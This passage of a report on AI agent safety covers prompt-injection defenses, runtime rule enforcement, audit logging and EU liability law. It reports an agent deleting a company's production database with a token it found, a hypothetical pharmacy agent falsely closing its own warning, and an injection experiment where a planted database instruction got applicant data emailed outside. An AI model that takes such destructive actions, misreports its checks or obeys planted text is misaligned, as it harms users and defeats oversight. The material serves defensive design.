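| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
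| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Its completion rate was higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same rules, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the "thinking" model o1. In the travel tasks, however, FIDES with GPT-4o completed only 41%, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent, because the rules already allowed most of the travel tools and the model handled the placeholder names poorly.

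Many of the failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Several banking tasks asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Pharmacies have similar tasks, such as changing a patient's dose when a specialist's letter calls for it. An agent under these rules would have to stop and let the pharmacist read the letter and confirm the change, which adds to the approvals she has to give.

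One of the successes is more worrying because the agent guessed from partial information. It was asked to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden because outsiders could have written it, so the agent judged by the amount alone and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as correct.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes its plan even earlier. One model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes the outside data. Other software tracks where each value came from and checks it before each tool call. Outside data can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add new ones. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number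 of tasks.

CaMeL reduced performance more in a newer test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on CaMeL. The test used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which one agent directs four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program could not respond to something the agent learned only during the task.

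Some of these failures could injure people. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or period, and the requesting program continued without detecting the substitution. In the pharmacy, an agent might request a patient's weight from this week, receive last year's and calculate a dose from it. A program that checks the date would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the need for the check.

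### When labels disappear between agents

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and the protection can fail when agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent coordinated two others, one that searched a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the search result as untrusted, but included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

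Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a separate data container. The receiving agent's planning model has no access to the container's contents, and the software rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points.

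These tests used none of the rules about who may read which data, so they measured only whether outside text could change an agent's plan. The method also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from one superior. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software inherits a CaMeL flaw that can leave a value labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

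Labels can also become too strict over a long run. If software condenses 40 turns into one summary and one of them contained a letter from outside, the whole summary is labelled untrusted, and the rules may then block everything that follows. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately.

### Drawings and readings from industrial plants

Some plant data can help an attacker cause physical damage. CISA and its partners put engineering configuration data first among the kinds to protect. This includes network diagrams, equipment lists, operating sequences and control system logic. A plant may run on the same design for decades, so a stolen diagram can stay useful to an attacker for that long.

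Process readings such as pressure, voltage and flow can be sensitive even though they soon go out of date, because a long series of them can reveal how a plant operates and when it is busiest. If a supplier trains a model on the readings, the model may retain traces of them long after the plant has deleted the originals. Collecting readings in one place for an agent to analyse also gives an intruder a single target.

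If a waterworks hires a supplier whose maintenance agent runs in a foreign data centre, encryption protects the readings in transit, but the supplier has to decrypt them to use them. CISA and its partners warn that a foreign company's government may compel it to act against the customer's interests. They advise operators to specify in the contract where the supplier stores data, how the data travels and whether the supplier may train on it, and to ask whether the product can run on site. A contract can't override foreign law, so a plant that can't accept this risk has to keep data such as its diagrams on its own systems.

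How an agent gets data also affects safety. If the agent logs in to the control network to fetch readings, an intruder who takes over the agent can reach that network. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push copies of the data to a separate server, where the agent can read them without lasting access to the control network.

When a plant pushes data to an agent, some traffic usually still flows back, because most network software expects the receiver to confirm each message. A data diode, which can physically transmit in only one direction, blocks this return traffic, but the plant then needs another way to detect lost messages. Otherwise, the receiving agent might mistake an hour-old pressure reading for the current one.

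One-way transfer protects the plant only against intrusion through the agent. Engineers still have to check the agent's maintenance advice before they follow it.

### Full logs and patients' privacy

An auditor wants a complete record of what a hospital's agent read, but that record is a second copy of patients' confidential data. Data minimisation, a principle of many privacy laws, means collecting and keeping only the data a purpose requires. Some laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also give people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as records the law requires a hospital to keep. But an audit record is valuable because nobody can change it unnoticed.

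The conflict is smaller if the agent reads less. An agent calculating an antibiotic dose may need the patient's weight, kidney results, allergies and current medicines, but not her psychiatric history. If the record system never sends the agent that history, the history never enters the log.

Redaction removes or masks sensitive details before the software writes a log entry. It suits details that no rule depends on, such as the patient's name when the entry has a patient number. But if the hospital masked the weight, nobody could tell from the log that the agent had used 93 kg.

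Shah and Kathrotia's design stores the full text separately, and the hash chain covers only the text's fingerprint, so the hospital can later delete the text without breaking the chain. But a fingerprint of a short value can reveal the value. There are only 1,701 possible weights between 30 and 200 kg to the nearest 0.1 kg, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in an instant and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes for the fixed identifiers in an entry. These are fingerprints that nobody can calculate without a secret key, and they would also protect a weight.

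The hospital can also encrypt each patient's text with a separate key and erase the text by deleting the key. The encrypted text and its fingerprint stay in place, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can read the text. This works only if the hospital deletes every copy of the key, including those in backups, and if no readable copy of the text survives in the agent's memory or on the supplier's servers. Details left unencrypted can still be revealing, such as an entry showing that patient 80417 received an order from the HIV clinic.

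All of these methods also remove evidence. After the hospital deletes the key for the 42 kg woman's order, an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the entry but can no longer check the dose. The hospital could check the order against its rules before deleting the key and keep the results, but nobody could then repeat the check or apply a new rule to the order.

The retention period must be long enough for harm to come to light. An agent's memory can extend this period under Shah and Kathrotia's design, which keeps the original text for as long as any memory based on it exists. If the agent remembers a patient's allergy for ten years, the hospital has to keep the source conversation for as long.

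Replacing an agent can accidentally shorten the time its logs are kept. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies that retire an agent to decommission its memory and make sure its own logs are "properly removed or repurposed". If the hospital replaced its agent every month and took this to mean immediate deletion, it would lose the evidence of any overdose discovered after the replacement. To keep that evidence, it would have to move the logs to the protected audit store before shutting down the old agent.

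## Enforcing rules before an action takes effect

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. It sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS also lost access to its recent backups.

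Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. He reports that the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands the user had not requested. But the rule was only text in the model's input, and no software checked the request against it.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company has recovered all the data, which happened after Crane posted, and that it keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane also claimed that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab explains that customers can limit a token to one project or environment, though he admits that Railway did not make this option obvious. As he describes them, these limits control where a token works but not which operations it permits,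 so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production database.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if they made it on its website. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a database lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour window to those requests as well.

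Runtime enforcement means checking an agent's proposed action against rules before the action takes effect. It requires rules that software can apply and a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass.

### From a written policy to a rule

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has a policy of "no high-risk drug without a second approval". Before a programmer can write the rule, the hospital has to settle what the policy leaves open. Potassium chloride is dangerous as a concentrated injection but routine as a tablet, so the hospital's list of high-risk drugs has to include each drug's form and strength. It also has to decide who may give the second approval and whether that approval still counts if the order changes afterwards.

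Suppose it requires approvals from two different pharmacists for exactly the same order. The software then needs these fields:

- the drug, form, strength and dose in the order
- the current list of high-risk drugs
- the identity and role of each approver
- the time of each approval and the exact order it covered

For a high-risk order *o*, the software looks for two earlier approvals by pharmacists, *a₁* and *a₂*, such that

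person(*a₁*) ≠ person(*a₂*) and content(*a₁*) = content(*a₂*) = content(*o*).

An order for ten units of insulin might go through the check like this:

| Time | Agent's request | Approvals on file | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Send 10 units | Pharmacist 118, for 10 units | Refer to a second pharmacist |
| 14:07 | Send 14 units | Pharmacists 118 and 124, for 10 units | Block |
| 14:08 | Send 10 units | Pharmacists 118 and 124, for 10 units | Allow |

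At 14:07, the agent has changed the dose by mistake, so neither approval covers the order. If the drug's code were missing, the software could not tell whether the rule applied. An auditor can record such a case as undecidable, but software that controls a live order must decide how to handle it. Referring the order to a person is usually safest, provided somebody is available to answer.

### Why "act in the patient's interest" cannot become such a rule

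A doctor might order the same dose of morphine for two dying patients with the same age, weight, diagnosis and test results. The dose will relieve their pain but make them sleep. That is in the interest of the first patient, who wants relief above all, but not of the second, who wants to stay awake for her daughter's visit. Any rule that depends only on these details must give the same answer for both orders, so it will be wrong about one of them.

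Adding a field for the patient's wishes would separate these two cases, but another pair might differ in something else, such as whether a wish is recent or whether relatives pressed for it. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter or set how much each one counts. The approval rule avoids this problem because the hospital itself decided which facts count.

The hospital can still write rules for parts of the policy, such as forbidding any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

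Some systems leave the remaining judgement to a language model. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some properties are hard to specify exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Their rule system, *Sapien*, developed mainly at Google, can ask a model a narrow yes-or-no question about the values concerned. In the pharmacy, the question might be whether a clinical note records a refusal of treatment. This could catch errors that fixed rules miss, but the model can answer wrongly, so the result is no longer a guarantee.

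### Rule languages for agents

A rule language lets an organisation write limits in a standard form instead of programming each one from scratch. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun present a language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response to enforce. The pharmacy's rule might look like this:

```
rule @second_approval
trigger send_order
check is_high_risk_drug
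      !has_two_approvals
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Just before the agent sends an order, the software runs two small programs, one for each condition. If the drug is high-risk and lacks two approvals, the software refers the order to a person. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. A pharmacist could read and criticise this rule, but what it does depends largely on the small programs. If "has_two_approvals" counted two clicks by the same pharmacist, the rule would look right but let through a high-risk order that only one person had approved.

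Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 25 kinds of risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. For a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results provide little evidence about unforeseen dangers.

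When given the vague requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", OpenAI's o1 model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A hospital that let a model translate its policies into rules would need somebody to check each rule against cases it should allow as well as cases it should block.

*AgentBouncer* (2026), a later paper by the developers of a competing system, reports less favourable results for AgentSpec, whose fixed rules both missed attacks and blocked harmless work. The attacks were hidden inside tools that looked harmless, so a rule that examined only the tool's name and inputs had little information for detecting them. AgentBouncer instead checks the requests that a tool makes to the operating system while it runs. It wrongly denied at least one such request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as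 a result, because tools can often recover from a denial.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that also examines each tool before the agent may use it, because a tool's description can omit what the tool does. The system's rules cover both individual tools and combinations of tools.

The PocketOS deletion shows why the location of a check matters. The agent sent the deletion command inside a general web request, so a rule triggered by a tool name such as "delete database" would have missed it. A check on Railway's server would have applied however the agent sent the request. Crane rightly argues for putting enforcement there, although the server cannot check the request against what the user asked the agent to do.

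### Rules that depend on earlier events

A rule that checks each order separately can't stop an agent from splitting a rejected 600 mg dose into two 300 mg orders. The software also has to count earlier doses, for example by adding up all the patient's orders for that drug over the past 24 hours and blocking the second 300 mg order if the total exceeds the daily limit.

Rules of this kind often require one event to come before another. Kekatos and colleagues write the requirement for approval as

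□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*)).

Somebody must have approved every destructive action *a* before it happens. The choice of *a* matters because, in the general version of the rules, an approval covered the whole run, so in a pharmacy one approved order would permit every later order in that run. Tying each approval to an order number closes this gap, and a time limit can stop an agent from using last week's approval today.

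In a replay of 1,931 successful attacks, the general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful step in 52.4% of cases and at that step in another 17.7%. A check before each action could have used both kinds of warning. But the rules also flagged many ordinary runs.

An agent can skip a necessary step even when every action it takes looks acceptable. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved and uses this unvalidated estimate to mark moving objects. The finished file passes a format check, and the car's planning software may then treat a pedestrian as part of the background. VIGIL would block the agent from marking objects because it tracks the estimate and finds no validation of it. In the pharmacy, a similar rule could require a check of a patient's weight before the agent uses it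 to calculate a dose.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues also applied it to 216 runs of published agent add-ons and confirmed violations of the applicable rules in 34. VIGIL can evaluate only what appears as a tool call, so it cannot detect a check skipped inside a script. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that history-based checks enforce links between actions only when the monitor observes those actions.

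Fixed rules suit an agent with one job, but an assistant with many jobs may need different rules for each request. For example, it should be able to send money when asked to "refund the person who paid me last week", but not when asked to "summarise my inbox". Sapien uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside text. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list past payments first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

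Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely, and checked whether each policy would still permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. Longer tasks seem to need more freedom, which an attacker can also use. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

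Other systems check the agent's whole plan before the first step. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites CaMeLoT, which turns the plan into a set of states and transitions and tests it against rules about the order of steps.

### What the Aegis experiment shows

Aegis checks each tool call before it runs. It extracts the call's text, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test before they took effect and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

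The delay is negligible, but the 48 blocked attacks are weak evidence that Aegis would stop others. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also chose the attacks in advance and did not report adapting any of them to Aegis.

If a hospital's pharmacy agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, a 1.2% rate of wrong stops means 120 a day. That rate comes from only six wrong stops in 500 calls, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55 to 260 a day. If one call a day were harmful, staff would have to find it among roughly 120 false alarms, and people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

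A stricter setting can catch more attacks at the price of more wrong stops. *Parallax* (2026) tested a similar checkpoint at two settings:

| System and setting | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 |
| Parallax, default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Parallax, strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

Blocking the last three attacks meant stopping 36% of harmless calls. One of the three was the deletion of a temporary file, which the judge model had rated low-risk. The test sets differ, so the table cannot show which system is better. The zero in the last column is based on only 50 calls.

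These numbers don't cover the pharmacy's most worrying error, an order for 465 mg based on a wrong weight. Such an order contains no suspicious text, so Aegis would allow it unless the hospital had written a rule that caught it.

### A simple device that overrides a complex controller

Engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents, because they could not prove that complex control software was safe. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes one solution, the Simplex design. A complex controller runs the process as long as things go well, and a much simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup. If things go wrong, a switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the process safe.

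The switch has to act early enough. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm, the water can rise by at most 2 cm per second, and the inlet valve takes five seconds to close. The level can rise another 10 cm after the device acts. If the sensor may also read 1 cm too low, the device has to close the valve at a reading of

100 − (2 × 5) − 1 = 89 cm.

The tank then cannot overflow, whatever the complex controller does. This guarantee depends on the sensor, the valve and the maximum flow. If the controller were an AI agent, a utility could replace it every month without repeating the safety argument.

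Chemical plants use the same principle in safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves, separate from those of the normal controls. If the normal controls let the pressure climb too high once in ten years, and the safety system meets SIL 2, meaning it fails at most once in 100 such events, then the pressure goes unchecked at most once in 1,000 years on average. Engineers can support this figure without testing either system for 1,000 years, but it holds only if the two systems don't fail for the same reason, as they could if they shared a sensor or power supply.

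Many hospital infusion pumps check the programmed dose against stored limits for that drug before the infusion starts. A nurse can override "soft" limits but not "hard" ones. If the right drug is in the pump and the nurse has selected the matching entry, a hard limit stops a tenfold overdose even if the doctor, the agent and the pharmacist have all missed the error.

Suppose the pharmacy's dispensing system rejects any single dose of the antibiotic above 500 mg. For the woman who weighs 42 kg, it would stop a tenfold overdose of 2,100 mg but release 465 mg, the right dose for someone who weighs 93 kg. Lowering the limit to 250 mg would protect her, but it would also block the correct dose for every patient over 50 kg. A limit of 5 mg per kilogram would work if the dispensing system took her weight from a scale in her bed. If it used the same record as the agent, it would also calculate her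 dose for 93 kg and release the 465 mg.

Other errors don't exceed any measurable limit. Penicillin can kill an allergic patient at a normal dose, and the only warning may be a sentence in an outside doctor's letter. An order for the wrong patient can also be within every limit, and an upper limit can't prevent the agent from leaving out a medicine the patient needs. To recognise these errors, the device would have to interpret letters and clinical notes. It would then be about as complex as the agent it controls, and engineers could no longer verify it thoroughly. Independent devices are therefore far better at preventing dangerous operation of a pump or boiler than at preventing errors in treatment decisions.

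Safeguards also have to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. If the pharmacy agent could edit the dose limits, one mistaken change could remove the protection from every patient. According to Crane, Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as its data, so the request that deleted the database also deleted the backups.

### When stopping is dangerous

Fail-safe design assumes that the process has a safe state to fall back on. For a tank being filled, that state is a closed inlet. A pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure has no such state, because the patient may die if it stops. In such cases, designers need a backup that continues the treatment, such as a second pump, and an alarm that alerts a nurse.

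Stopping can also be unsafe in traffic. In one AgentSpec test, a self-driving car commits a violation if it stops in the fast lane behind an obstacle instead of changing lanes. The rule o1 wrote to prevent collisions made the car brake suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The hand-written rule instead adjusted the following and overtaking distances, which is less likely to cause a rear-end crash.

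Halting an agent between two steps can also be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the pharmacy agent is replacing one blood thinner with another. If a rule stops it after it cancels the old order but before it sends the new one, the patient receives neither drug. If it sent the new order first, a stop between the steps could leave her receiving both. The dispensing system could instead accept the replacement as a single request and carry out both changes or neither.

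Enforcement doesn't ensure that the agent does its work, either. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a planted instruction can cause an agent to give up, and Sapien can't prevent this because there is no forbidden tool call to block. An urgent antibiotic order could then wait unnoticed in a queue. The hospital needs a separate timer that alerts a pharmacist when an order has waited too long.

### Which actions people can undo

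In the pharmacy, the chance to reverse an order shrinks at each stage:

| Action | How to reverse it | Last chance |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Delete the draft | Before the agent sends it |
| Send an order | Cancel it | Before the system releases the dose |
| Release a dose | Fetch it back | Before the patient takes it |
| Give a dose | Usually impossible, though some drugs have an antidote | None |
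| Email a record outside the hospital | Ask the recipient to delete it | None that the hospital controls |

The strictest checks belong just before an action becomes irreversible. Tiffany and colleagues note that the need for human confirmation depends on whether an action is irreversible and how much risk the user accepts, and that neither is evident from the user's request alone. The hospital, not the software, therefore has to decide when each tool requires confirmation.

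Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this, because an agent can type it too. A code sent to the owner's phone would work better, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Under the new rule, a deleted database stays recoverable for 48 hours. But restoring data does not undo everything that happened while it was missing. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

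A recovery window also helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of discovering that his database was gone. If an agent deleted one patient's allergy entry, the hospital might not find out until she next needed penicillin.

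## Who must keep records and who answers for harm

If the overdose makes the 42 kg woman seriously ill, she may sue for compensation, a regulator may demand a report, and her family may ask who was to blame. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate someone for harm. A regulatory duty, such as keeping logs, is an obligation to a public authority, and a company can breach it without hurting anyone. Moral responsibility depends largely on what people knew and what they could have done differently.

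### How an agent divides responsibility

In one version of the invented case, a nurse typed 93 kg, the agent queried the weight and then falsely closed its own query, and a pharmacist approved the order with no warning on her screen. Four parties might have to answer for the result:

| Party | Legal liability | Regulatory duty | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | Compensation if the agent was defective | Build in logging, report serious incidents | Did it know that the agent falsely closes queries? |
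| Hospital | Compensation if it or its staff were negligent | Keep logs, assign competent supervisors | Why did it press for a short queue? |
| Supplier of the record system | Compensation if its software was defective | Give the developer the technical information it needs | Could its software have flagged two conflicting weights? |
| Pharmacist | Professional negligence, which her employer often covers | Follow her profession's rules | Could she have noticed the error? |

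Nobody listed in the table chose a dose of 465 mg. The developer can blame the hospital's instruction to keep the queue short, the hospital can point to the pharmacist's approval, and the pharmacist can say that the agent had removed the warning. Different parties may control the things that shaped the agent's behaviour, such as its training, instructions, tools and data.

The pharmacist is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. An approval entry alone is therefore weak evidence of her moral responsibility.

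### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main record-keeping and oversight duties only on "high-risk" systems. AI that serves as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. The Act also lists as high-risk AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

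The pharmacy agent would probably count as a medical device. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prescribing software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs a notified body's assessment under current device law.

The Act's coverage of utilities is less certain. Amendments in July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component to a system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. The data section of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) determines this purpose. Systems meant solely for efficiency or automation don't qualify. The Act would therefore cover an agent that shuts off a pump when the pressure gets too high, but perhaps not one that schedules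 maintenance, even if a bad schedule could burst a pipe.

Medical devices may also leave the Act's scope. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed lowering the risk class of some medical software, according to the medical-technology section of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). If the pharmacy agent fell into the lowest class, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk under the Act. Germany's TÜV association warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act altogether. The association's members earn money from product testing, so they have an interest in keeping the rules.

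### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

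One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by the date that applies to it comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could launch a pharmacy agent in July 2028 and stay outside these rules as long as its design did not change significantly. Suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, so whether an agent stays outside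 the rules may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in industrial machinery, including those on keeping logs and reporting incidents, into the separate rules for machinery. The added requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Logs, human oversight and incident reports

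Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (here the hospital) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, such as privacy law, provides otherwise.

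The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. It doesn't explicitly require this for a medical agent, so a pharmacy log without the approving pharmacist's name might satisfy Article 12, although an auditor couldn't use it to check whether the hospital followed its approval rule.

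Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The hospital must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a hospital could comply even if its supervising pharmacist missed one dangerous draft in four.

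Under Article 73, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A developer that fixed a faulty pharmacy agent before reporting the incident, without saving the old version, could breach this rule.

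For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Companies report deaths and injuries under device law, which has similar deadlines. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days for certain serious incidents. All these periods start when the company learns of the incident, so they wouldn't have led to earlier detection of the 2026 intrusions that went unnoticed for months.

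### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

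Software now counts as a product even if customers use it only as a cloud service. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. If the software in the hospital's drug reference moved a decimal point, the supplier could be liable, but if an editor had typed the wrong dose, the supplier could argue that the error was in the information.

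Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* lists others who may be liable, including component makers, importers and providers of related services. A company that substantially modifies a product may also count as its manufacturer, even if it only reconfigures the software. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A pharmacist's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer of a defective agent owes the patient, though the developer may seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

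A hospital that only uses the agent is generally outside the directive, so the patient would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address gaps in national rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

A directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries have been slow to write. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted such a law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on similar changes until January 2027.

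### Disclosure and presumptions

Patients rarely have the evidence to prove that software was defective. If a patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, notes that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets, for example by allowing redacted documents. They can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

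A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

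The disclosure presumption clearly applies if the developer has the log of the woman's order and refuses to hand it over. If nobody made the log, the developer can argue it has nothing to disclose. She might then rely on the presumption about safety requirements, because the AI Act requires logging. That would work only once the Act's high-risk rules applied to the agent, and only if the court accepted that logging rules protect patients against overdoses. If the log is on the hospital's servers, the developer isn't withholding it, so she would need another way to get it.

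### What a missing log could cost the developer

Suppose the woman claims €200,000 from the developer. If the log shows that the agent copied 93 kg from the record and correctly left its query open, she has perhaps a 30% chance of winning. Without the log, the court may presume a defect, and the developer has little evidence to rebut it, so her chance might be 80%. If instead the log shows that the agent invented the weight, her chance with the log might be 95%. With these invented figures, the developer's expected payments are:

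| What the log shows | Log available | Log missing | Cost of the missing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied a wrong weight | €60,000 | €160,000 | €100,000 |
| The agent invented the weight | €190,000 | €160,000 | −€30,000 |

In the second row, the developer saves €30,000 because the log is missing. If it must decide in advance whether to keep logs, keeping them saves money if at least about 23% of claims are like the first row, since 0.23 × €100,000 is about 0.77 × €30,000. But a developer that waits until after an overdose has a financial reason to get rid of only the damaging logs. National penalties for destroying evidence and an outside copy of the log's fingerprints both reduce that temptation.

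The developer also has to keep its records for as long as an injured person could sue. She has three years from the time she knows of the harm, the defect and who is liable, within an overall limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that emerge slowly. A developer could meet the AI Act's six-month minimum, delete the log in the seventh month, and have no log to defend itself with when the patient sues in the second year. Ten years of the pharmacy's log entries would take up less than 80 gigabytes, so storage is a weak reason to delete them. Privacy is a better reason to delete the full text, but the developer would have to weigh it against the risk of a claim.

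### US rules for medical devices and the power grid

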